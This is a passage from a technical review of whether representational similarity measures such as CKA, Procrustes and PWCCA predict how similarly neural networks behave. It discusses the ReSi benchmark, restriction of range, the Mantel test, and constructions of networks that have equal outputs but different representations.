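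For the HANS test, Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT base that another group had released. Each started from the same pretrained model and was fine-tuned with a different seed to decide whether one sentence follows from another. HANS contains pairs in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but does not follow from it, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that relies on shared words gets these wrong. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy on this part of HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

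All three scores tracked some of this variation, even though they were computed without any HANS sentences. This complicates the earlier test of specificity, which counted sensitivity to the seed as a flaw. Changing the seed has little effect on probing accuracy but can greatly affect performance on HANS, so whether a score should be insensitive to the seed depends on the behaviour of interest. Plain CCA, which gives full weight to even the smallest directions, averaged 0.58 across the layers, slightly above PWCCA.

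The correlations behind these averages vary widely by layer. The correlation for CKA was 0.658 at layer 7 but 0.192 at layer 12, the last layer, where the correlation for PWCCA was 0.574. CKA may do worse there because fine-tuning makes the largest components of the last layer reflect the answers on ordinary sentences, and the models mostly agree on those answers. Resampling the 100 models 2,000 times gave the same order in layers 8 to 12: PWCCA first, then Procrustes, then CKA. The differences in these layers were statistically significant, but those in earlier layers often were not.

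### Where all three scores fail

The correlations fell sharply when the pretraining seed varied as well. This experiment used 100 copies of BERT medium, a smaller model with 8 layers, made by combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. One test used sentence pairs that require recognizing antonyms, and the other used pairs that require reasoning about numbers. On the number test, the correlations at most layers could easily have arisen by chance.

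Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that variation from two sources may be harder to track. Neither explanation fits the image classifiers well. The 100 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and had only one source of variation, the random seed. Their accuracy on photographs with added noise ranged from under 25% to about 40%, so there were differences to detect. The average correlation over 19 kinds of corruption was still only about 0.06. For Procrustes distance, the correlation ranged from −0.23 on images with altered contrast to 0.17 on images with one type of noise.

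The HANS test may have been easier because its models shared a starting point. All 100 were variants of one pretrained network, while in the harder language test 90 of the 100 models had a different pretraining seed from the reference. Differences due to pretraining could hide the smaller differences that affect accuracy, much as random starting weights make weight distance uninformative. The two tests also differed in model size and in the behaviour they measured, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Computing the correlations within each pretraining seed would be a better check.

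Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, improved on these results by comparing several layers at once. For each layer, they turn the table of similarities between inputs into a table of probabilities for moving from one input to another. They then multiply the tables for all eight layers together and compute CKA on the products. Two inputs end up strongly linked if a chain of similarities connects them through the successive layers. This raised Spearman's rho from 0.23 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. (Their table has the headings for rho and tau the wrong way round.)

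The figures for plain CKA are averages over single layers, so the improvement looks larger than it might in a comparison with the best single layer. On antonyms, the best single layer reached 0.315 with CKA and 0.346 with PWCCA, so combining layers still helped. On numbers, layer 6 alone reached 0.260 with CKA, more than the combined score. But nobody would know in advance to pick layer 6, and even 0.41 is too weak to predict reliably which of two models is closer to the reference in accuracy.

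### What a gap in accuracy misses

Two models can be equally accurate but make errors on different inputs. A similarity score that correctly detected this difference would do worse on the benchmark, because equally accurate models are supposed to have the smallest distance. Low correlations can therefore result from a poor similarity score or from using accuracy, a poor measure of behaviour.

Choosing the most accurate model as the reference reduces the problem. Ding and colleagues point out that a weak model may differ more from other weak models, which make different mistakes, than from good ones. How much this choice helps depends on the best model's accuracy. If the reference is right on 99% of inputs and another model on 90%, their disagreement must lie between 9% and 11%, so the accuracy gap is nearly as informative as the disagreement. If the accuracies are 40% and 35%, roughly the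 situation for CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images, the disagreement can be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The noisy-image test, where the accuracy gap is least informative about disagreement, was also one of the tests with the lowest correlations.

Accuracy remains a common way to score functional similarity. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) stitch the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and divide the stitched network's accuracy by the second network's. The ratio is 1 whenever the two accuracies match, even if the stitched network and the second network make different predictions on many inputs.

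## Twenty-four similarity scores against predictions

Comparing outputs directly, rather than by accuracy, avoids this problem. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested similarity scores against both accuracy and outputs. Earlier comparisons, by Ding and colleagues and then by Hayne and colleagues, covered only a few popular scores. ReSi, short for "representational similarity", is a benchmark with 24 scores (the 2024 preprint had 23), 14 architectures and seven datasets. It includes image classifiers, language models and graph neural networks, which label items joined by links, such as papers that cite one another.

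Two of its six tests use predictions. For each combination of architecture and dataset, Klabunde and colleagues trained or fine-tuned ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. For each of the 45 pairs of networks, they computed every similarity score from the activations of the last hidden layer. They also measured how much the two networks differed in accuracy and in outputs, using Jensen–Shannon divergence and disagreement for the outputs. The result for each score is its Spearman correlation with these differences across the pairs, with the sign set so that a positive value is good.

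The last hidden layer is a favourable place to test a similarity score, because only the final classifier comes after it. Nobody needs a score there as a substitute for comparing outputs, since anyone who has the activations can get the outputs with one more small calculation, while the scores can be slow to compute. For ResNet101, a 101-layer image classifier, CKA took 110 seconds per comparison on average, and the slowest score took over an hour. The tests are useful for checking scores that people apply elsewhere, such as in earlier layers or between networks with different sets of labels.

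### Correlations with outputs

The paper's main example uses one architecture and dataset from each domain: a graph network that labels linked photographs, BERT on film reviews, and ResNet18 on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The table gives the correlation with Jensen–Shannon divergence for nine of the scores:

| Score | What it compares | Graph | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
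| CKA | Similarities between inputs | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| RSA | Ranks of similarities between inputs | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Procrustes | Activations after the best rotation | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Jaccard | Each input's ten nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Rank similarity | The same neighbours and their order | 0.30 | 0.56 | −0.15 |
| Soft matching | Units paired by correlation | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
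| PWCCA | Weighted canonical correlations | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| GULP | Predictions by linear regression | 0.38 | −0.30 | 0.07 |
| Magnitude | Length of the average activation vector | 0.06 | 0.11 | −0.38 |

Of all 24 scores, Procrustes and RSA did best on the graph, rank similarity for language, and soft matching for vision. A negative value means pairs with more similar activations tended to have more different outputs. The correlations with accuracy gaps were generally weaker, at 0.27, −0.06 and 0.36 for CKA and 0.28, −0.14 and 0.21 for Procrustes.

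For each input, Jaccard similarity finds the ten other inputs whose activations are most similar to its own in each network, then divides the number of inputs in both lists by the number in either. If the lists share five inputs, the score for that input is 5/15, or 0.33. The score for the two networks is the average over all inputs.

GULP is the most surprising failure, since its purpose is to measure how differently linear regressions perform when they use one representation or the other. The explanation may lie in a setting. GULP has a parameter λ that reduces the influence of directions in which the activations hardly vary, and ReSi set it to 0. For centred representations with D and D′ units, the formula then simplifies to

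GULP² = D + D′ − 2·Σρᵢ²

where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations. This gives every direction equal weight, however small, so it ranks pairs in the same order as plain CCA based on squared correlations. A larger λ might have done better.

Small changes in how the representations are prepared also affect the correlations. ReSi includes a second version of Procrustes distance that doesn't scale the representations to length 1. Its correlations were −0.18, 0.49 and 0.10, compared with 0.63, 0.40 and 0.24 for the scaled version. Larger activations in the last hidden layer can make a classifier more confident, but keeping differences in overall size improved the correlation only for language.

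One reason for the modest correlations is that the final layer does not use much of what these scores compare. ResNet18 has 512 units in its last hidden layer. With 100 labels, the probabilities depend only on differences between 100 weighted sums of those units, so at most 99 directions affect the output. Activations can change in the other 413 without affecting the output, but the similarity score will still change. Almudévar and Ortega found a similar pattern in 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Pairs whose representations were nearly identical, up to a simple transformation, almost always worked when stitched together, with over 95% of the original accuracy, but so did many pairs with dissimilar representations.

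### How much the example leaves out

The full results vary far more than the example suggests. These are average correlations with Jensen–Shannon divergence, calculated from the paper's detailed tables:

| Score | Graph (10 combinations) | Language (6) | ImageNet-100 (7) | CIFAR-100 (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Procrustes | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

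The two vision columns use the same seven architectures. On ImageNet-100, ResNet18 tied for CKA's highest correlation, 0.30, and three architectures had negative correlations. The difference between datasets is therefore much larger than the difference between CKA and Procrustes.

The language results include SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion weights, making it small by current standards but much larger than BERT. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model with different seeds. CKA's correlation with Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.52 on film reviews and 0.08 on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Another score, which averages the cosine between two models' representations of the same input after the best rotation, did worse than CKA on film reviews (0.39) but better on MNLI (0.66).

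### Networks built to differ

The remaining four tests don't use outputs. Three use groups of networks trained in different ways and check whether similarity scores are higher for networks in the same group than for networks in different groups. The fourth checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

In the shortcut test for image classifiers, Klabunde and colleagues gave each class its own colour and added a small coloured dot to every training image. In one group of five networks, the dot's colour always matched the correct class. In another it matched for 75% of images, and in a third the colours were random. A network can learn to classify images by the dot's colour instead of the picture. All the networks then received the same test images, with randomly coloured dots.

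To grade a score, they list all the pairs from most to least similar and check how far the same-group pairs come first. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair comes before every mixed pair. With three groups of five there are 105 pairs, of which 30 are within a group, so a random order would give about 0.29. The shortcut results for five of the scores were:

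| Score | Graph | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| GULP | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

For vision, GULP separated the groups perfectly, yet its correlation with outputs on the same architecture and dataset was only 0.07. The shortcut test involves detecting a large difference in training, whereas the output test involves ranking pairs of networks that all had the same training. Klabunde and colleagues also made the groups easier to tell apart by discarding the ones trained with 25% or 50% correct dots, because their behaviour overlapped with that of other groups. Cosine similarity between weights likewise separated training runs but was of little use for ranking pairs from different runs.

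A perfect score on the shortcut test is therefore good evidence that a similarity measure can detect a major change in what a network relies on, at least in that setting, but weak evidence that a CKA of 0.8 means closer behaviour than a CKA of 0.7. The language column shows that measures can fail even this easier test. For BERT, the shortcut was an extra token at the start of each review, and CKA did little better than a random order, although the groups clearly differed in accuracy when the token was unreliable. With the same reviews, CKA's test score reached 0.87 on SmolLM2.

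Other recent comparisons also rely on known groups. *Measuring the Measures* tests how well scores separate families of image models, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* tests whether scores group models with matching architectures and training. These tests have the same limitation, since a score can separate model families without ranking the members of one family by behaviour.

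### When the networks are too alike

Klabunde and colleagues varied only the seed, so that nothing else could explain a correlation. But the resulting networks behave similarly, and a narrow range of behaviour lowers the correlation even if the score is just as accurate as it would be over a wider range.

Suppose that a similarity score equals the true output difference plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true differences have a standard deviation of s, the Pearson correlation between score and truth is

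r = s / √(s² + 1)

r is 0.95 for a varied collection with s = 3, but only 0.29 for a uniform one with s = 0.3. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. The score's errors are the same size in both cases, but in the uniform collection they are larger than the differences the score is supposed to detect.

A low correlation in ReSi can therefore mean either that a score doesn't track differences in behaviour or that the networks differed little in behaviour. Knowing how much the outputs varied in each set of networks would help distinguish the two. But the low correlations still matter to anyone choosing between networks trained in the same way, because the behaviour of those networks varies over the same narrow range.

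The largest correlations in ReSi probably come from an unusually wide range of differences between networks. For the larger of two vision transformers on CIFAR-100, CKA's correlation with output differences was 0.89, and even its correlation with accuracy gaps was 0.90. Most other scores also did well there, including some that did badly almost everywhere else. One or two poorly trained networks among the ten could produce this pattern. The shortcut test also fits this explanation. CKA scored 0.74 for this architecture and at least 0.91 for the other six, and large differences between networks within a group would be expected to lower the score.

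A shared starting point is not enough to explain the results. Both vision transformers began from pretrained weights, unlike the other image classifiers, and a shared starting point might also have made the HANS test easier. But the transformers also began from pretrained weights in the ImageNet-100 comparisons, where CKA's correlations were 0.04 and −0.07.

### Forty-five pairs from ten networks

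The usual test of whether a correlation could be due to chance assumes independent data points, but the 45 pairs of networks aren't independent. Each of the ten networks appears in nine pairs, so one unusual network affects all nine.

Suppose nine of ten networks are interchangeable and the tenth, J, differs from them in both its activations and its outputs. The nine pairs that include J have low similarity and a large output difference, and the other 36 have high similarity and a small difference, so the rank correlation is perfect. The chance of this agreement is one in ten, because it only requires the same network to be the odd one out in both measures. If the 45 pairs were independent, the chance of the same nine standing out in both would be about one in 886 million.

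The Mantel test gets this right by shuffling networks instead of pairs:

1. Put the similarity scores in a table with ten rows and ten columns, one for each network, and put the output differences in a second table.
2. Compute the rank correlation between matching entries, counting each pair once.
3. Shuffle the networks' names in the second table, so that whole rows and the corresponding columns move together, and compute the correlation again.
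4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one.

In the example, J returns to its own position in a tenth of the shuffles, and the correlation is perfect again. In all the other shuffles the correlation is slightly negative, so the p-value is 0.1. The ordinary test goes wrong because it treats J's nine pairs as if they could scatter across the table, which could never happen with real networks.

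The effect is still large when the other nine networks vary. If J's pairs stand out in both tables but the remaining 36 pairs have no relation, the expected rank correlation is about 0.48. The ordinary formula assigns a correlation that high a p-value below 0.001. Many of the better correlations in ReSi are about this size, so a single unusual network could account for them.

The significance marks in ReSi's vision results match the ordinary formula and show that counting pairs can easily mislead. For ResNet18 on ImageNet-100, ReSi marks a correlation of 0.21 for a score based on linear regression as significant at the 5% level, but not a correlation of 0.26 for a different score, distance correlation. The regression score has two values for each pair of networks, because predicting network A's activations from B's gives a different result from predicting B's from A's. Having 90 values instead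 of 45 lowers the threshold for significance from 0.29 to 0.21, although there are still only ten networks.

Testing many scores at once adds to the problem. On ImageNet-100, the paper reports 164 correlations between similarity and accuracy gaps, from 24 scores and seven architectures. It marks 12 as significant at the 5% level, and four of those are negative. Chance alone would produce about eight even if the pairs were independent. This is almost no evidence that any of the scores tracks accuracy among such networks.

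The Mantel test doesn't correct for testing many scores or for restriction of range, and it doesn't show whether a correlation is large enough to be useful. The best remedy for the first two problems is to train more networks whose behaviour varies by a known and useful amount. Neuroscientists face a related difficulty when they compare tables of differences between brain responses, because the entries depend on one another. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes measures that allow for this dependence.

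### A wider range of behaviour

Collections with more variation produce higher correlations. In *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, a master's thesis at New York University, Yellapragada (2020) compared CKA with Jensen–Shannon divergence for networks of seven architectures trained on CIFAR-100. The correlation was 0.75, using ReSi's sign convention. Part of this correlation may come from differences between architectures, since two networks with the same architecture could be more alike in both activations and outputs.

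The thesis then covers reinforcement learning, in which a network, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agents had to cross an empty square grid from one corner to the opposite corner, and they output a probability for each possible action. Yellapragada trained agents on grids of four sizes and compared them on three. Across the 12 combinations, the Spearman correlation between CKA and the similarity of the action probabilities ranged from 0.46 to 0.92 and averaged 0.72.

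These agents ranged from nearly perfect to almost useless, so a score that only separated good agents from bad ones would have a fairly high correlation. Each bad agent also adds a row of large differences, as J does in the example above. The inputs varied between comparisons too, because Yellapragada used the positions that each pair of agents reached in their own attempts. A bad agent can therefore change the correlation by visiting different parts of the grid as well as by choosing different actions there.

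Even when the correlation was high, CKA did not reliably estimate how different two agents were. The slope of the best-fitting line varied more than fourfold between combinations, so a 0.1 fall in CKA corresponded to a rise in Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.02 in one case and 0.09 in another. Yellapragada suspected that the layers after the measured one were responsible, and narrowed the measured layer from 64 units to 8. This raised the average correlation to 0.78, but the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for agents trained on the largest grid and compared on the smallest.

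The relation did not hold at all for untrained networks. CKA varied between pairs of them, but their outputs hardly differed because they all gave every label nearly the same probability.

Yellapragada also built two networks with almost identical representations and nearly opposite outputs. Both used the same frozen image classifier to turn photographs of cats and dogs into 512 numbers. Each network then used a different part of those numbers, and one learned from correct labels while the other learned from swapped ones. Their CKA was 0.99 when measured before the point where they diverged, but the rank correlation between their outputs was as low as −0.95. The difference arose after the measured layer, so CKA did not detect it, as with the four-weight network whose last weight changed sign.

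## Networks built to have equal outputs and different representations

The cat-and-dog networks in Yellapragada's thesis had nearly the same representation and nearly opposite outputs. Networks with the same outputs and very different representations are just as easy to build. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how different the representations can be in linear networks, which have no activation function.

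A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by one matrix of weights and then multiplies the result by another:

h = W₁x, and the output is W₂h = W₂W₁x

The vector h is the hidden representation of x. The network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it has a hidden layer, and many choices of W₁ and W₂ give the same product. If the hidden layer is wide enough, every local minimum of the training error is also a global one, so one can write down all the best solutions exactly.

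Now take any invertible matrix Q and insert it after the first layer, with its inverse before the second:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

The output stays the same for every input, while the hidden representation changes from h to Qh. CKA stays the same if Q is a rotation, but not if Q stretches or skews the representation. Klabunde and colleagues argue that a score should ignore exactly the transformations that turn a representation into one we consider equivalent. If "equivalent" means that the next layer can produce the same outputs from either representation, CKA ignores too few transformations.

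### One stretched feature

Suppose a layer has d units whose activations are uncorrelated, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. A second network makes the first unit's activation a times as large and divides that unit's outgoing weights by a, so its outputs are identical. Let X be the first representation, with one row for each of n inputs, and let Y = XD be the second, where D = diag(a, 1, …, 1). Then

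XᵀX = n·I, YᵀX = n·D, YᵀY = n·D²

Putting these into the formula for linear CKA gives

CKA = (a² + d − 1) / (√d · √(a⁴ + d − 1))

With d = 2 and a = 10, this is 101 / (1.414 × 100.005), or 0.71. As a grows, the terms with a dominate and CKA tends to 1/√d:

| Stretch a | 2 units | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
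| 10 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

*POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget chosen data, proves that mildly uneven stretching changes CKA at most in proportion to the stretch. In this example, a small stretch changes CKA even less, because CKA is the cosine of the angle between (a², 1, …, 1) and (1, 1, …, 1), and a cosine is nearly flat around its maximum. A wide layer needs a larger stretch before CKA falls much, but CKA can then fall further.

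The squared Procrustes distance for d = 2 and a = 10 is 0.45, so that measure also distinguishes two networks with the same outputs. PWCCA correctly gives a distance of 0 because it is invariant to all invertible linear transformations. The example also works in ReLU networks because it only rescales one unit by a positive factor.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, multiplied an artificial representation by random invertible matrices instead of applying a single stretch. The matrices had normally distributed entries, and CKA fell to about 0 even when the entries had a small mean and a small spread. The cause is probably the same as with a single stretch. If the entries' mean equals their standard deviation σ, a matrix for 1,000 units stretches one direction by about 1,000σ and every other direction by at most about 63σ.

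Davari and colleagues think ignoring invertible transformations may sometimes be desirable, because the proof by Kornblith and colleagues doesn't cover layers with fewer units than inputs. Small networks often have such layers, and so do the last stages of many large ones.

### Four sets of solutions

The hidden layer can vary in more ways than inserting Q allows, because training data usually leave some of the weights undetermined. Suppose each input consists of three numbers. The target depends only on the first, while the second varies and the third is always zero in the training data. The hidden layer may represent the second number as long as the output weights cancel it, and the weights on the third number can take any value without affecting the training error.

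Braun and colleagues divide the solutions with the lowest possible training error into four overlapping sets. In the table, X has one column per input, so W₁X contains the hidden activations:

| Set of solutions | What else they minimise | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
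| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

"Similarities" here means the dot products between the hidden activations for each pair of inputs. CKA compares these dot products. The output of a least-squares solution must not depend on the third number in the example above, but its hidden activations can.

A task with 16 items, such as a pea, shows how much a network's hidden representations can vary while its outputs stay the same. Each item had a random vector as its input and 31 yes-or-no properties as its target, such as being alive or being a plant, and the properties formed a tree. One general solution performed the task perfectly with hidden activations that formed a picture of an elephant. In the minimum-representation-norm solutions, items close together in the tree had similar activations. In the minimum-weight-norm solutions, the similarities reflected both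 the tree and the random input vectors.

### Random walks through equal networks

Braun and colleagues then moved networks through these sets by changing their weights. At each step of a walk through the general solutions, they added a little random noise to the weights and then used gradient descent to bring the training error back to its minimum. For the two minimum-norm sets, they used the exact formulas and varied only what the formulas leave free, mainly a rotation of the hidden layer.

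Braun and colleagues compared pairs of walks by representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each network, they computed the distance between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs, then took the Pearson correlation between the two networks' lists of distances. The correlation between two least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably during the walks, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. A shorter version of the paper reports that scores between networks computing different functions drifted in and out of statistical significance, so whether a researcher found a significant similarity could depend only on when the walk stopped. The correlation between solutions from the same minimum-norm set stayed constant.

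The task for these walks had only four training inputs, which make six pairs. Correlations between so few values are often large by chance, and with six independent values a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The proof that the hidden similarities are almost arbitrary holds for any number of inputs, but this simulation does not show how large the fluctuations would be with thousands of inputs.

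Even a comparison that ignores invertible transformations does not reliably show whether two of these networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues also measured how well a linear regression could predict one network's hidden activations from another's, a common way to compare artificial networks with brain recordings. The accuracy of the prediction depended mainly on which sets the two networks came from, and much less on whether they computed the same function. Least-squares solutions predicted the others well because they carried the irrelevant parts of the input. Minimum-norm solutions had discarded those parts, so they predicted least-squares solutions poorly even when the function was the same.

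### Why small norms restore the link

Let H be the hidden activations of one solution, with one column per input. Inserting Q changes the quantity that minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise to

‖QH‖² + ‖W₂Q⁻¹‖² = tr(M·HHᵀ) + tr(M⁻¹·W₂ᵀW₂), where M = QᵀQ

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Making M larger raises the first term and lowers the second. If the network uses every hidden direction, the sum is strictly convex in M, so exactly one M is best. The dot products between inputs are HᵀMH, which also depend on Q only through M. Choosing the smallest norm therefore fixes these dot products, and the only freedom left is a rotation, which leaves M unchanged and which CKA ignores.

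A network can copy its two inputs to its outputs with W₁ = diag(a, 1) and W₂ = diag(1/a, 1), where a is the factor by which the first feature is stretched. The squared weights add up to a² + 1/a² + 2, which is about 102 when a = 10. A network with the smallest possible norm would have a = 1, which means no stretch and a sum of 4.

Two minimum-norm solutions of the same kind that compute the same function have the same hidden similarities, but two with the same hidden similarities can compute different functions. For example, if one network learned the task with the outputs for "cat" and "dog" swapped, its hidden similarities would be unchanged, because the swap affects only W₂. Unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, comparing the two kinds of minimum-norm solution with each other gives an imperfect score even when they compute the same function.

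### What noise favours

Training error does not favor a small norm, so Braun and colleagues looked for practical advantages that might. They ruled out better performance on new data by proving that a network can reach the lowest possible error on a second dataset, given its solution to the first, with almost any hidden representation.

Requiring networks to tolerate noisy inputs doesn't determine their hidden representations either. Independent input noise raises the expected error by an amount proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the function the whole network computes. The networks that perform best under input noise are the least-squares solutions, and the similarities between their hidden representations of different inputs are almost arbitrary.

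Noise in the weights is different because it acts on each layer separately. Noise in W₁ is multiplied by W₂, and noise in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activations, so large values in W₂ or the activations increase the output error. Braun and colleagues show that, with suitably scaled noise, the expected error is lowest for exactly the minimum-representation-norm solutions. In the copying network above, if the two inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, adding independent noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the average squared error by about 8σ² without the stretch and 204σ² with a = 10.

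High test accuracy and tolerance of noisy inputs are therefore no evidence that a trained network's representation is comparable with another network's, though tolerance of noise in the weights is some evidence. This argument depends on the noise being the same size in every weight of a layer. If the noise were proportional to each weight, stretching a unit would make no difference, because the larger incoming errors and the smaller outgoing weights would cancel.

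The proofs cover only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues ran similar tests on two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST from small initial weights. They altered the trained networks in four ways that leave the output unchanged on the training images:

- They multiplied units' incoming weights by a constant and divided their outgoing weights by it.
- They added units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
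- They duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights of both copies.
- They changed the incoming weights along directions in which the training images never vary.

Without noise, none of these changes raised the test error. Noise in the weights harmed the rescaled, enlarged and duplicated networks more than the originals, though it harmed the duplicated networks less because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out. In the enlarged networks, the random activations of the added units have no effect on the output as long as their outgoing weights are exactly zero, but noise makes those weights non-zero. Noise in the inputs harmed only the networks whose weights had been altered along the unused directions.

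In another test, they adjusted a ReLU network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it predicted for any training image. This result is weaker than the one for linear networks because the network's probabilities and its predictions on new images could still change.

### Moving some of the points

Davari and colleagues changed CKA by moving the activations for some of the inputs while leaving the rest in place. If the moved points all shift by the same distance in the same direction, CKA between the original and the altered representation tends, as the distance grows, to

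[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · (‖m‖² / s) · √r

Here ρ is the share of points that stay in place, m is their average activation after centring the original representation, and s is the average squared length of all the original points. The effective number of dimensions, r, is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and equals the number of units if the variance is spread evenly.

Moving a single point far enough can bring CKA close to zero. CKA centres each representation, so moving one point has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, and we can set ρ = 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and a point that starts at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is about 0.0001 × 1 × 10, or 0.001, even though the two representations would be identical for the other 9,999 inputs.

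A shift in the representation doesn't change the output if it is at right angles to all of the next layer's weight vectors. A shift can also leave classes on the correct side of every boundary. Davari and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. A common nonlinear version of CKA also fell, except when they set it to respond only to very close neighbours.

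They repeated the test on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Moving a class in a direction that kept it on the same side of the boundaries quickly brought CKA to about 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both the original and the altered representations with over 90% accuracy. Moving one image among 10,000 could also lower CKA drastically, but the image had to move much farther, so an ordinary outlier would lower CKA less than the limit suggests.

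### Training a network to a chosen CKA map

These shifts were artificial edits to stored activations, but Davari and colleagues also retrained whole networks to produce chosen CKA scores. Researchers often compare architectures using CKA maps, which are tables of the scores between every pair of layers in one network. The retraining minimised the sum of two terms, one that kept the outputs close to those of the original network and one that pulled the map towards a target. After each step, the method rebalanced the terms according to how much accuracy the network had lost.

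The original CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Making its first and last layers as similar as possible by CKA reduced this to 85.4%, making all layers similar gave 85.5%, and making all layers dissimilar gave 85.4%. Davari and colleagues also trained networks whose CKA maps resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. They made wide versions of ResNet-34 produce the CKA map of a narrow one, which changed accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Making the layers of a vision transformer dissimilar had a larger effect, lowering its accuracy from 88.7% to 85.2%.

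In the network whose layers were all made similar, training had moved a group of images from a single class far away from the rest. This is the method the formula describes, although nobody had specified it in training.

The results show that CKA maps can change greatly with little effect on accuracy. The term that preserved the outputs probably also kept disagreement low, but Davari and colleagues report only accuracy. The maps compare layers within one network, so they don't directly show how much CKA between two separate networks can change.

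### Whether ordinary training produces such networks

A defender of CKA could object that all these networks are artificial, because someone chose Q, moved the points or added a target map to the training objective. Davari and colleagues concede that many applications may never encounter some of their transformations. Braun and colleagues point out that their own analysis ignores how a network reaches its solution, and that gradient descent may favour small norms. Researchers call such a preference implicit regularisation because it comes from the training method rather than an explicit term in the objective.

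The best theoretical support for the reply comes from Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. They study deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which behaves approximately as if it minimised

average loss + η · (average squared length of the gradient)

where η is the learning rate. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the loss alone but changes the gradients, shrinking those of one layer and enlarging those of the other. As with the norms above, there is one best balance. Ziyin and Chuang prove that at this balance, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of another up to rotation and scale, which would give a CKA of 1. This holds even if the networks differ in depth and width and receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs. Almost all the other solutions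 with the lowest loss lack this property, so the training method alone accounts for the match.

*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports the same effect in an experiment. Two deep linear networks trained separately on randomly transformed MNIST images ended up with matching representations in every pair of layers.

The theorem assumes conditions that realistic training does not meet: the networks are linear, they reach the global minimum of the combined objective, and their remaining prediction errors do not depend on the input. Ziyin and Chuang note that the match breaks down for general targets, where the last condition fails. Weight decay is another complication because it favours balanced weight sizes in neighbouring layers, while the gradient term favours balanced gradients, and the two often conflict. Each can determine a definite representation,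 but not necessarily the same one. Two networks trained with different amounts of weight decay could therefore have the same outputs and different representations, even if nobody manipulated them.

Real networks also never have exactly equal outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that compute probabilities from the dot products of a final representation with one vector per label, as most classifiers and language models do. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, their final representations are related by an invertible linear transformation, provided that the representations and label vectors use every dimension. But Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee this, even approximately.

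Their counterexample arranges the labels' clusters in a different order in each model. For every input, both models put almost all the probability on the same label, and they differ only in how they divide the tiny remainder among the other labels, which hardly affects KL divergence. Lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced KL from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations stayed at or below 0.001. Canonical correlation ignores invertible linear transformations, so no such transformation would make the two models' representations similar.

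Nielsen and colleagues constructed these models too, but they saw a similar rearrangement in ordinary training. They trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional final representation. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The average canonical correlation between the two networks' representations was 0.55, although their test losses were almost equal at 1.19 and 1.18. Their outputs still differed substantially, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, which makes rearrangements more likely. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

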